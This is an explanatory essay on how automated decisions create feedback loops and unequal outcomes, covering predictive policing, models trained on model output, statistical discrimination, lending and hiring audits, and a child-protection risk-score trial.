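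Many simulations leave out the effect of patrols on crime. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which uses crime data from Baltimore, omits it and notes that a system's bias might even change direction over longer periods. A short test that finds bias against one neighbourhood, or no bias, may therefore not predict how the system will behave after several years.

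### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

Using only reported crimes keeps patrols from directly affecting the records, but it works well only if victims everywhere are about equally likely to call the police. Akpinar and colleagues tested what happens when reporting rates differ. In Bogotá, Colombia, the chamber of commerce regularly surveys about 10,000 residents on whether they have been victims of a crime and whether they reported it. In the first half of 2014, the share of victims who had gone to the police ranged from 13% to 33% across 19 districts.

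From these figures the researchers simulated six years of crimes and marked some of them as reported. They trained one model, similar to PredPol's, on all the crimes and another on the reported ones alone. Each model then picked 50 hot spots a day from a grid of squares one kilometre wide. The model with complete data gave every district about the right number, while the other moved hot spots from districts where people seldom reported crimes to districts where they often did:

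| District | Residents who were victims | Victims who reported it | Predicted hot spots as a share of the true number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 20.4% |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 126.1% |

The model trained on reports also required more true crime in some districts than in others before it picked a square. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15% of victims reported the crime, needed on average 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy.

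In this simulation, patrols affected neither crime nor reporting, so the distortion came entirely from the starting data. The urn model suggests that adding discovered crimes would not correct it. If two areas have the same crime rate but 13% of victims report it in one and 28% in the other, the first gets 13/41, or 32%, of the patrols. Officers discover crimes where they patrol, so discoveries split in the same proportions and the first area's share stays at 32% however much weight the discoveries get.

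People in poor or Black neighbourhoods don't always report less crime. Usaquén, one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, would have got too few patrols, while Kennedy, which is mostly working-class, would have got too many. In one American study that Akpinar and colleagues cite, victims reported 44% of assaults in which the victim and attacker were both Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial combinations.

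Dividing each district's predictions by its reporting rate brought the number of hot spots per district much closer to the truth in the simulation, but the model often picked the wrong squares within a district. This correction scales every square in a district by the same number, so it can't show which ones had the most unreported crime. To find those squares, the city would need a separate survey for each of hundreds of small areas. Surveys also usually record where victims live, but the police need to know where the crimes happened.

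*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) takes a more modest approach that needs only the crime records. It compares each area's pattern of reports with those of similar areas and flags the ones that stand out. A city can use these flags to decide where to investigate, but they don't measure missing crime, because an unusual area may just have different patterns of crime.

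Crime reporting can also become part of a feedback loop. Another study that Akpinar and colleagues cite found that Milwaukee residents became much less likely to report crimes, particularly in Black neighbourhoods, after the news media publicised police violence against an unarmed Black man there. If bad policing in an area makes its residents stop calling the police, software that relies on their calls will rate the area as safer than before.

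### Models trained on other models' output

Language models and image generators can create loops on a much larger scale, because people publish their output online and developers collect web pages to train later systems. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, studied this by building chains of models. In some chains, each model learned from labels the previous model had assigned, and in others, each image generator learned from the previous generator's pictures.

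Both kinds of chain disproportionately harmed minority groups. Generators converged on the majority, and their mistakes accumulated until little of the original information was left. In one experiment with CelebA, a celebrity photo dataset, accuracy fell by 15% and the minority group disappeared. Such losses could happen even when the original dataset was unbiased.

Chance alone can make a small group disappear from the data. Suppose a model learns from 100 portraits, 10 of them of people from a minority, and then generates 100 new ones, each with a 10% chance of showing someone from that minority. It might produce 8 minority portraits, or 13, and the next model, trained on those portraits, would have an 8% or 13% chance instead. If the number ever reaches zero, it stays there. Without new photographs of real people, one of the two groups will eventually vanish, after about 65 rounds on average,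 and there is a 90% chance that it will be the minority. This happens more slowly with larger collections and faster if the model produces too many typical pictures.

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) found that how much bias grows depends closely on whether a model's output resembles a random sample of its training data. In the earlier example, "she" follows "the nurse said that" 90% of the time in a collection of text. A model that writes "she" 90% of the time preserves that proportion, but one that always picks the most likely word writes "she" every time, so a successor trained only on its output would have no examples of any other pronoun after that phrase.

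New human writing limits the distortion, much as residents' reports do in the urn model. If half of each new collection comes from people who still write "she" 90% of the time, and half from a model that always writes "she", the share of "she" is 95% in every round, which is higher than in the human writing but doesn't keep growing.

A feedback loop can also be used to reduce unfairness. Wyllie and colleagues did this by adjusting the training data in every round so that each combination of groups, such as women with darker skin, was represented. They call the general approach algorithmic reparation, meaning the deliberate use of models to redress past discrimination. It requires someone to decide what the right mix of people is, which can't be determined from the data.

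Developers may not notice that they need a remedy. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) repeatedly trained language models on artificial text based on short professional biographies. Gaps between demographic groups widened well before the usual signs of deterioration appeared, and they widened most when models trained repeatedly on their own output. Meanwhile, the models sometimes became better at predicting text, a standard measure of quality, so a developer who watched only that measure could miss the growing gaps.

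## When do automated decisions change the people they judge?

In the simulations of predictive policing, patrols distorted the records of crime but did not change the residents. Decisions about jobs and loans can also change what people do, and accurate records then show the change. Acting on a false prediction may therefore make it true before anyone checks it.

The sociologist Robert Merton named this process in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948). He defined it as a false belief about a situation that leads people to behave in a way that makes the belief come true. In his example, a sound bank fails because depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. His main concern was race. White trade unionists of his time defended keeping Black workers out of their unions by saying that Black workers broke strikes. Many had done so after the First World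 War, when exclusion from unions and from a large range of jobs left thousands with few other ways to find work. Merton concluded that the exclusion had come first, because Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries whose unions had begun to admit Black workers.

A model trained on strike records from before that change would have confirmed the unionists' opinion, and its predictions would have been accurate.

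### Coate and Loury's model

Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy starts with a false belief. In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) showed that low expectations of a group can persist even when every employer's belief is correct and the groups started out identical.

In their model, workers first decide whether to acquire a skill, such as by working hard at school. Employers can't see who has it. They see only a worker's group and an imperfect test result, and they set a standard for each group. A worker acquires the skill if its cost, c, is no more than the expected benefit:

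c ≤ ω · [F_u(s) − F_q(s)]

Here ω is the value of getting the better job, and s is the standard. F_u(s) and F_q(s) are the chances that an unqualified and a qualified worker fall short of the standard, so the bracket is the amount by which training raises the chance of getting the job. Training does not improve a worker's chances if the standard is so low that everyone gets the job or so high that nobody does.

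Suppose the job is worth $8,000 to a worker, and training costs are spread evenly between $0 and $10,000 in both groups. On the test, half of trained workers pass and half get an unclear result, while 20% of untrained workers get an unclear result and the rest fail. An employer gains $4,000 from a trained worker in the job and loses $10,000 on an untrained one, so giving the job to workers with unclear results is profitable only if at least 71% of them are trained.

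If employers accept unclear results from a group, training raises a worker's chance of getting the job from 20% to 100%. This increase is worth $6,400, so 64% of the group train. If employers reject unclear results, training raises the chance from 0% to 50%. This increase is worth $4,000, so only 40% train.

| Employers' policy on unclear results | Workers who train | Unclear results that come from trained people | Workers who get the job |
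|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 64% | 82% | 71% |
| Reject | 40% | 63% | 20% |

Each policy is profitable given the behaviour it produces, because 82% is above the required 71% and 63% is below it. Economists call such a self-confirming combination of policy and behaviour an equilibrium. If employers accept unclear results from one group and reject them from the other, their experience will keep confirming both policies.

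The hiring policy itself produced the second group's lower rate of training, which is an example of life's bias. The data contain no statistical bias. Employers lose too, because they have fewer qualified people to choose from. No single employer can fix this, because workers train before they know which employer they will meet, so they respond to the standard employers generally apply.

### Why a quota may or may not work

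Coate and Loury then asked what happens if the government requires employers to give the better job to both groups at the same rate. Suppose the second group makes up 4% of workers. Employers must give the better job to 71% of that group, though they still expect only 40% of it to be trained. Because the minority is so small, the cheapest way to comply is to leave the majority's standard unchanged and accept every minority worker whose result is unclear, along with 40% of those who fail.

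An untrained minority worker now has a 52% chance of getting the job. Training raises that chance by only 48 percentage points, compared with 50 before the quota, so slightly fewer people train. Employers respond by accepting more people who fail, which further reduces the incentive to train. The process settles with 36% of the minority trained. Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium. The minority has many more good jobs than before, but would lose them if the government lifted the quota.

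Small changes to the example reverse the outcome. If the job is worth $6,000 and a trained worker earns the employer $5,000, then 48% of the majority and 30% of the minority train before the quota. Employers hire only 58% of the majority, so they can match that rate by accepting about a quarter of the minority workers who fail. Training now raises a minority worker's chance of being hired by 59 percentage points, up from 50, so more of them train. In each later round employers accept fewer people who fail, until the minority trains as often as the majority. The quota can then end without changing anyone's behaviour.

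| Value of the job | Majority who train | Minority before the quota | Minority under the quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | 64% | 40% | 36% |
| $6,000 | 48% | 30% | 48% |

As a rough rule, Coate and Loury expect a quota to end the stereotype when the test reveals little about who has trained, or when training is a poor investment for the average worker. Otherwise, a quota may or may not end it. Paying minority workers a bonus for reaching the better job is usually safer than paying or forcing employers to promote them, because a bonus makes training more attractive whatever standard employers set for promotion. But if employers never promote anyone from a group, a bonus gives its members no reason to train, and a quota may be the only way to make progress.

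A rule that ignored group membership would give everyone the same reason to train. Coate and Loury set this rule aside because, to check that an employer followed it, an outsider would have to see everything the employer considered. Software that stores its inputs and scores makes this check easier, although proxies for group membership could still bring back unequal standards.

The model proves that both outcomes are possible but doesn't show which is more common. It also assumes that wages stay fixed and that workers know what standard they will face. A 15-year-old deciding how hard to study may have only a vague idea of that standard.

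### French cashiers and their managers

A low expectation can also affect how people use skills they already have. Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, studied 204 new cashiers in 34 shops of a French supermarket chain, over 4,371 working days. They classed the 28% of cashiers with North African or sub-Saharan African names as belonging to a minority.

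The cashiers worked with different managers on different days and had no say in their shifts, which a computer program assigned to match expected demand. Glover and colleagues could therefore compare the same person's work under several managers. They measured the managers' bias with an implicit association test that paired French and North African names with words for good and bad employees. To allow for managers who were worse at their jobs, they compared the change in minority cashiers' work with the change in other cashiers' work under the same managers.

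| Measure of work | Average for all cashiers | Effect on minority cashiers of a manager one standard deviation more biased |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | 1.6% of days | 1 percentage point higher |
| Time worked beyond the schedule | About zero | 3.3 minutes less |
| Scanning speed | 18.5 articles a minute | 0.28 fewer |
| Time between customers | 28.7 seconds | 1.2 seconds longer |

The effect on absence is large compared with the average, and the other effects are small. The true effects may be bigger because the association test is noisy. When people take it twice, their two scores have a correlation of only about 0.56. The average manager was also 1.35 standard deviations from neutral, so ordinary managers had larger effects than the table shows. Since the chain paid cashiers by time worked, Glover and colleagues estimate that minority cashiers would have earned 2.5% more if all their managers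 had been unbiased.

A lack of skill can't explain these results, because workers' skills don't change from one day to the next. Open hostility doesn't seem to explain them either. In a later telephone survey, which half of the cashiers answered, minority workers did not say that the biased managers disliked them, and they reported that these managers gave them less of the unpleasant cleaning work. Minority workers were also less likely to remember the biased managers. Cashiers of all backgrounds worked better under managers they later remembered, so Glover and colleagues think biased managers mostly spent less time with minority staff. They could not rule out that the managers made cashiers more conscious of stereotypes without the cashiers noticing.

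The managers took the test about 17 months after the study period, so poor work by the cashiers could have caused the bias. This seems unlikely, because the study compared managers of the same cashiers, and 85% of the managers had been at their shop for more than ten years, long enough that a few new cashiers would hardly have changed their views.

The chain's overall figures would not have revealed a problem. Across all days, minority cashiers served about 2% more customers than the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Under unbiased managers, they served 9% more. The likely reason is that the chain had set a higher standard when hiring minority applicants, and biased managers then offset that advantage by lowering their performance. A model trained on the overall figures would predict equal performance from both groups. That prediction would be right as long as the managers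 stayed the same, but it would hide the fact that minority cashiers would outperform the others if they were treated better.

The chain offered a longer contract to 30–40% of the cashiers, based partly on their scanning speed and attendance. The managers on a cashier's shifts could therefore have affected whether the cashier was kept on, as well as that week's pay, but Glover and colleagues don't know which cashiers the chain kept.

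### Does a high interest rate cause default?

Lenders usually charge higher interest rates to borrowers they consider risky. Pagan and colleagues describe an outcome loop in which the higher rate itself makes default more likely.

Karlan and Zinman (2009) give two reasons why borrowers with high interest rates may default more often. People who already expect trouble repaying may be more willing to accept an expensive loan, or the expensive loan may give people more reason to default. Only in the second case would the lender's decision have changed the borrower.

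High interest rates may attract borrowers who are more likely to default, or may themselves make borrowers default. To separate these effects, Karlan and Zinman (2007), in *Observing Unobservables*, randomised the terms of 58,000 loan offers that a South African lender sent by post. Some people who had accepted a high rate were then given a lower one. If high rates attract worse borrowers, these people should still have defaulted more often than people offered the low rate from the start. According to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, they did not.

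Other trials suggest that the rate itself matters. In *Forbearance vs. Interest Rates*, Aydın (2024) gave randomly chosen borrowers different kinds of debt relief. A lower interest rate reduced late payment the most, even though it cut borrowers' payments by less than the other kinds of relief did. Borrowers also responded to payments that were not yet due, so a shortage of cash was only part of the explanation. In another trial, which Innovations for Poverty Action summarises, higher rates reduced demand and repayment so much that raising them would have cost the lender money.

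How long a false prediction lasts depends partly on how the lender sets interest rates. Suppose 10% of a group would default at the ordinary interest rate, but a model predicts 20%. If the lender adjusts the interest rate gradually, and every extra point of predicted risk adds 0.4 points of real risk, then 14% default. A model retrained on that result predicts 14%, so the interest rate comes down and 11.6% default in the next round. With further rounds of retraining, the error slowly disappears.

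Now suppose the lender has only two interest rates and charges the higher one to anyone with a predicted default risk above 12%. If the higher rate causes 14% of a group to default, the retrained model predicts 14%, so the group keeps paying the higher rate and 14% keep defaulting. As in Coate and Loury's model, the opposite record could have confirmed itself for the same people. If they had been charged the lower rate and 12% or fewer had defaulted, the model would have kept them at that rate. The lender could discover this by giving some of them the lower rate.

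### Can equal approval rates hurt the people they are meant to help?

If a refusal can hold people back, one might expect more approvals to help them. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, showed that this depends on who gets the extra loans, because a borrower who defaults ends up with a worse credit score than someone who never got a loan. Their model gives the average change in a group's score as

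Δμ = Σ π(x) · τ(x) · Δ(x)

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x, and τ(x) is the chance that the bank lends to them. Δ(x) is the expected change in a borrower's score, which combines a gain for repaying and a loss for defaulting, weighted by how likely each is.

For example, let repayment raise a score by 50 points and default lower it by 100. A loan then helps on average if the chance of repayment is above 67%. If the bank earns $1,000 from a repaid loan and loses $4,000 from a default, it makes money only above 80%. People between those two figures would benefit from loans that the bank has no reason to offer. Suppose a disadvantaged group of 100 consists of these people:

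| People | Chance of repayment | Expected change in score with a loan |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90% | +35 |
| 20 | 75% | +12.5 |
| 30 | 50% | −25 |
| 20 | 20% | −70 |

A bank interested only in profit lends to the first 30 and raises the group's average score by 10.5 points. If it has to approve the group as often as a better-off one, the effect depends on how high that common rate is:

| Loans per 100 people | Change in the group's average score |
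|---|---|
| 30 (profit only) | +10.5 |
| 50 | +13.0 |
| 60 | +10.5 |
| 80 | +5.5 |
| 90 | −1.5 |

At 50 loans the rule helps the disadvantaged group. At 60 the group does exactly as well as it would have without the rule. At 80 it does worse than it would have, though its average score still rises, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. At 90 the average score falls, which they call active harm. The risk of harm is greatest when the disadvantaged group is small, because the bank then chooses a common rate close to the one that suits its other customers.

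Another rule requires equal approval rates only among people who would repay. Under some conditions it avoids active harm that statistical parity would cause, but neither rule is better in every case. The repayment-based rule can even make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would for profit alone. This can happen when the group is very unequal, with a few excellent borrowers making up most of those who would repay. If the bank already approves a larger share of reliable borrowers in this group than in the other, the rule makes it lend less to the group.

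Liu and colleagues also applied the model to American credit scores from 2003, under various assumptions about the bank's profits and how much scores change. The results agreed with the theory. The researchers assumed the score changes instead of following real borrowers, so the simulation shows how the rules would work with a realistic spread of scores but doesn't measure what any lender's customers gained or lost.

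Two of the model's assumptions matter a lot in practice. The first is that the bank risks more than the borrower, which guarantees that lending for profit never lowers a group's average score. This assumption fails if a lender profits from fees even when customers default. The second is that the bank estimates people's scores correctly. If it underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, as it might when people have little credit history, it lends that group too little to begin with, and a rule that requires more loans is more likely to help.

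### When fairer lending also pays

In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) examined whether a bank that gives more weight to fairness must always accept larger losses. On a fixed set of data, it usually must. But when they compared lending policies after each had changed its own population, they found conditions under which a fairer policy did at least as well on both fairness and losses, and better on one of them.

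The bank in the earlier example expects to break even on a borrower with an 80% chance of repaying. If the borrower repays and their chance of repaying again rises to 85%, the next loan will earn $250 on average. If the borrower defaults, the bank refuses the next application and loses nothing more. Compared with refusing, making the first loan therefore raises the bank's expected profit in the next round by $200. This gain also makes it worthwhile to lend to borrowers slightly below 80%.

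The result is strongest for rules that improve the position of the worse-off group without lowering anyone's approval rate. A rule that only narrows the gap may also turn away good customers from the other group, and the bank gains overall only if the benefit from the worse-off group's improvement is larger than that loss. Valdrighi and colleagues used the same kind of credit data as Liu and colleagues, covering white and Black consumers. They found that policies that gave fairness little weight did worse than at least one fairer policy once the population had changed. This was true of more of these policies when repayment raised credit scores by more relative to how much default lowered them.

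The comparison counts losses only after people's scores have changed, so it omits what the bank loses on the first round of extra loans. That loss is small for borrowers near the break-even point but grows quickly for those further below it.

A bank can also gain while some of its customers become worse off. Some institutions judge a policy by its accuracy and count every reliable applicant they refuse as an error. Valdrighi and colleagues show that such an institution can benefit when borrowers default, because people whose finances have collapsed are easier to classify, which lowers its error rate.

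Developers can also account for later effects when they train a model. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes models that are as accurate as possible within limits on delayed harm. Training them requires a measure of how each decision later affected the person. Without that information, the alternative is to experiment. Valdrighi and colleagues point out that such experiments can be hard to defend, for instance if a court decided bail by tossing a coin.

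### What people conclude from the results

Self-fulfilling predictions also affect the beliefs of decision-makers. Merton noted that Mississippi spent five times as much on the average white pupil as on the average Black pupil, while one of its politicians cited the small number of Black doctors as proof that Black people were inferior. Merton thought such evidence often produces sincere belief, even in people who helped to create it. He therefore doubted that education campaigns would do much against prejudice. Teachers often shared the beliefs they were supposed to correct, and the facts outside the classroom seemed to support those beliefs.

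The employers in Coate and Loury's model are right that fewer people in one group have trained. Their only mistake would be to conclude that the group is less capable by nature. Coate and Loury suggest that a firm that understood the process could test its beliefs by trying different promotion standards on its own staff. Retraining a predictive model on the firm's old decisions doesn't test those beliefs, because each new batch of records comes from people who faced the old standard. The predictive model's accuracy will appear to keep improving, which a manager may reasonably take as a reason to trust it. In the French supermarkets, the shift program accidentally provided such a test by moving the same cashiers between managers.

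People may also adopt a belief directly from software, but this is harder to establish. In the hiring experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, participants saw the biased recommendations as they chose, and the researchers did not test whether their choices had shifted once the recommendations were removed. The experiment therefore measured compliance, which might end when people stop using the software. It was also brief. A recruiter who uses the same system for years has far more time to absorb its bias, but also more chances to meet good employees whom it would have rejected.

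## Are automated decisions more unequal than human ones?

People also make unequal decisions, as did the managers who held back minority cashiers in French supermarkets and the unions Merton described that kept Black workers out. A disparity in an automated system therefore has to be compared with the disparity people would have produced instead. Suppose a program invites 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants to an interview. It has halved the gap if the recruiters it replaced invited 50% and 30%, but more than doubled it if they invited 50% and 46%.

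To compare screening software fairly with human recruiters, both must judge similar applicants and fill a similar number of places, because a stricter cut-off can by itself change the gap between groups. Such comparisons are rare because once a company starts screening with software, its recruiters no longer judge the same applications. Researchers often have to find data on human decisions elsewhere.

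### How large employers treat identical applications

The largest set of such figures comes from Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. They chose up to 125 jobs at each company, each in a different county, so that no single local manager could determine a company's result. Each job received four pairs of applications. One application in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name.

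Employers contacted 24% of applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, which is about 9% of the rate for Black applicants. Most companies had small gaps, and the fifth with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women were contacted equally often on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

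There is thus no single human baseline. A company that already treats both groups alike has no direct discrimination for software to remove, but other companies have much more room for improvement. HR Brew's *Assumed white job applicants receive 9.5% more interview offers on average* reports that the worst companies, many of them in the car trade, favoured white applicants by 23%. *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024) graded 97 of the employers and named them for the first time.

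These figures don't reflect only human decisions either, since some of the companies probably used screening software. But the gaps were similar whichever outside firm ran a company's hiring website, so Kline and colleagues doubt that algorithms explain why some companies had larger gaps. The gaps were much smaller at companies that called applicants from a few central phone numbers, which may mean that central personnel offices restrain local managers.

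### More room for judgement, larger gaps

Another audit, *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (Braun, Bushnell and colleagues, 2026), suggests why a fixed procedure might help. In 2016 and 2017, the researchers sent 36,880 applications to 9,220 job adverts from invented new graduates, whose names and qualifications they assigned at random. Employers called back about 15% overall. Compared with white men, the callback rate was 2.1 percentage points lower for Black men and 1.4 points lower for Black women.

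The gap in callback rates between white and Black men was 5.1 percentage points in management jobs but only 1.7 in office and administrative support. In management, a Black man would have to send about seven applications to get as many calls as a white man would get from five.

Braun and colleagues think the difference lies in how much an employer has to rely on personal judgement. They score each occupation with a discretion index:

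E = B / (B + P)

B rises with the amount of analytical and interpersonal work, which is hard to assess from a résumé. P rises with the amount of routine work, which an employer can check with a test or certificate. A job with a B of 2 and a P of 1.2 scores 0.63, while one with a B of 1.2 and a P of 1.8 scores 0.4.

The paper's best evidence comes from the randomly assigned qualifications. In jobs with a low index, a sales internship narrowed the gap between white men and everyone else by 4.1 points, and a combination of programming and data skills narrowed it by 3.7. Both estimates exceed the original gap of about two points, so they are probably too high. In jobs with a high index, the same qualifications did not narrow the gap.

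The researchers couldn't assign discretion to jobs at random, however. Most of the variation in the index comes from a few occupations, and by the strictest test, the overall link between discretion and gaps could be due to chance. Kline and colleagues also found no clear link between a job's tasks and its racial gap once they compared jobs within the same company.

If human discretion widens gaps, software has an advantage because it applies the same rule to everyone. But a uniform rule can still produce unequal results. Duke Power applied its diploma requirement to all applicants, and it excluded Black applicants at a higher rate than white ones.

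### Four million applications and one vendor

Until recently, outsiders had hardly any data on how hiring software affects real applicants across many companies. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the records of pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants by having them play online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

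The games measure traits such as processing speed, planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in its database. The model therefore favours applicants who resemble those employees, so the client's earlier hiring helps to define a good applicant. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommends those above 0.5, who make up 58% of applicants for the average position. The employer is very likely to reject the others without anyone reading their applications.

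The games contain no obvious information about race, and pymetrics tries to remove group differences from each model before using it. Bommasani and colleagues tested the results for adverse impact, a legal standard that American regulators use to decide which hiring practices to investigate. A position meets the standard if a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group, and if the difference is too large to blame on chance. With s for a group's selection rate, n for its number of applicants and p for the selection rate of the two groups combined, the two measures are

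impact ratio = s₁ / s₂

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where group 2 is the most successful group. The ratio must be below 0.8, and z must be at least 1.96 in size. If a model recommends 40 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 white ones, the ratio is 0.67 and z is 2.8 in size, so the position shows adverse impact. If it recommends 12 of 30 and 18 of 30, the ratio is the same, but z is only 1.5 and the difference could be luck.

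Bommasani and colleagues applied this test to each position separately, with a correction for the number of tests:

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
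| Recommendations lost, compared with the most successful group | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Only about 40% of applicants gave their race, and the test left out positions where fewer than 30 did, so the true number of affected applications is probably higher.

### Why pooled figures looked fine

Researchers at pymetrics had earlier combined the results for all positions and found no adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues also found none when they pooled their data. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

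The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, explains the problem with an imaginary tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse work and rarely for finance. With numbers added, suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each kind of job:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended |
|---|---|---|
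| Warehouse | 70 | 50 |
| Finance | 40 | 60 |
| Both together | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 |

The pooled rates are identical, even though the finance model fails the four-fifths test. In the real data, gaps rarely cancelled out so completely, because only four positions showed adverse impact against white applicants. More often, the many positions with small gaps seem to have masked those with large ones in the pooled rates.

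American guidelines call for assessing each job separately, because someone rejected for a finance job isn't helped by a hiring tool's high acceptance rate for warehouse jobs. New York City requires audits of hiring software, but its official example appears to combine results from different positions and employers, so a vendor like pymetrics could pass despite unequal results for individual jobs.

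### What the pymetrics records leave out

Bommasani and colleagues state in their summary for Stanford HAI that applicant-screening software increases racial bias. But their study does not compare the software with human screeners, so it has no evidence on whether recruiters would have produced smaller gaps from the same applicants.

The audit by Kline and colleagues doesn't supply the missing comparison, although its result is close to the one at pymetrics. Employers in the audit contacted Black applicants about 0.92 times as often as white ones, and the pooled ratio at pymetrics was 0.90. The audit measured direct discrimination, because it compared identical applications. The pymetrics figure compares real people, who differ in schooling, experience and choice of job, so it includes any effects of earlier bias on them, along with any fault in the games or the models. Recruiters judging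 the same people might have added direct discrimination to some of those differences. They would also have read résumés instead of game scores, and the gaps in résumés may be larger or smaller than the gaps in scores.

The records also don't show whether the recommended applicants were better at the job. In the United States, adverse impact is enough to start an investigation, but the result then depends on whether the test is relevant to the job, as it did in the Duke Power case.

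### Rejection by every employer

When many employers use the same vendor, a person who applies to several of them may be judged in much the same way each time. Bommasani and colleagues call this an algorithmic monoculture. The vendor pymetrics keeps an applicant's game results for 330 days, and every model that assesses the applicant in that time uses them. Some companies shared a model, so an applicant who failed at one was certain to fail at the other.

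Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each application had an independent 42% chance of rejection, the overall rate, only about 3% would have been rejected all four times. Bommasani and colleagues calculated this more carefully, using each position's rejection rate, and found that total rejection was more common than chance would predict for every number of applications. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten, which is only about 21 people.

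The researchers then had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models. Every applicant would have got at least 52 recommendations. But few people can apply that widely. In a simulation limited to jobs that similar applicants had applied for, people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

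For a human comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used the audit by Kline and colleagues, where total rejections were no more common than chance would predict. They suggest that the excess may therefore be distinctive of screening by a single vendor. This comparison is weak because the audit's applicants were equally qualified by design. Real applicants vary, and recruiters deciding separately would also tend to reject the same weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent measure of how good their applicants were.

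*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) raises a different objection, that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the employers share an algorithm. A shared algorithm changes who the ten are, but they need not come from a disadvantaged group, and many separate biases can also add up to exclusion. The argument is correct about the total, but the total matters less to someone who applies every year. Separate judgements would tend to spread the rejections among different people, while a shared algorithm may keep rejecting the same ten. Long unemployment does more damage than a short spell, so the same total can cause more harm.

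### Mortgages from online lenders

In lending, researchers can compare companies that rely on software to different degrees. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* that lenders rejected between 0.74 and 1.3 million minority applications for American mortgages from 2009 to 2015 because of discrimination. They found no discrimination in approvals by FinTech lenders, which take applications through online platforms.

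Minority borrowers did pay higher interest rates, by an average of 0.079 percentage points on a mortgage to buy a home, or about $240 in the first year of a $300,000 loan. In the published version, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) put the total cost of such differences at more than $450 million a year. They compared borrowers whose loans carried equal risk, so differences in creditworthiness should not explain the gap.

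FinTech lenders had price gaps similar to those of other lenders on mortgages that the government-sponsored enterprises (chiefly Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac) turn into securities. On loans that the Federal Housing Administration insures, FinTech lenders had smaller gaps than other lenders for mortgages issued from 2009 to 2015 and refinancing loans issued in 2018 and 2019.

A lender's software can treat people alike when deciding who gets a loan but still charge them different rates, possibly because approval depends mostly on whether the borrower is likely to repay, while the rate also depends on what the borrower will accept. The rate differences were largest in neighbourhoods with many minority residents, where a borrower's address could serve as a proxy for race.

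But borrowers choose their own lenders, so the two kinds of company may have customers who differ in ways the researchers couldn't see. Traditional lenders also use software, so the comparison is between two kinds of business that differ in more than automation.

### A randomised trial in child protection

A randomized trial can remove selection bias. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied a Colorado county where teams of social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From November 2020 to March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned households to have their risk scores either shown to the teams or hidden from them. The trial covered 4,681 children.

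The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the authorities would take the child into foster care within two years. Its designers had built similar tools elsewhere, including the one in Allegheny County that Eubanks criticised. They trained this one on about 500,000 past cases, mainly using families' histories with child protection services. They left out race and ethnicity, and the model had no information about the new allegation, which the workers discussed themselves. Workers did not have to use the score but looked at it in at least 73% of cases.

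Officials decide which children enter foster care, so a model trained to predict those decisions could reproduce the prejudices of earlier social workers. Grimon and Mills therefore judged the results using hospital records, which covered every child whether or not anyone had investigated the family. They combined several kinds of hospital visit that often accompany maltreatment into one index of harm.

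Children whose scores were visible had 0.05 standard deviations less harm than the others. Hospital admissions with injuries fell by 21%, from 0.17 to about 0.13 per child, though that result alone is only weakly significant. The teams did not investigate more families overall, and the total number of hospital visits didn't change significantly, so the improvement probably isn't due to parents avoiding hospitals.

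The score's effect on racial gaps is more striking but less certain. Among children with below-average risk scores, teams that did not see the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than a non-Black child. Teams that saw it investigated both groups at about the same rate. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. Across all Black children, the score lowered the investigation rate by an estimated 13 percentage points, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

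Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also appeared to shrink by at least half, but none of these reductions is statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four gaps together, but Grimon and Mills traced that result to an error in how they had used their statistical software.

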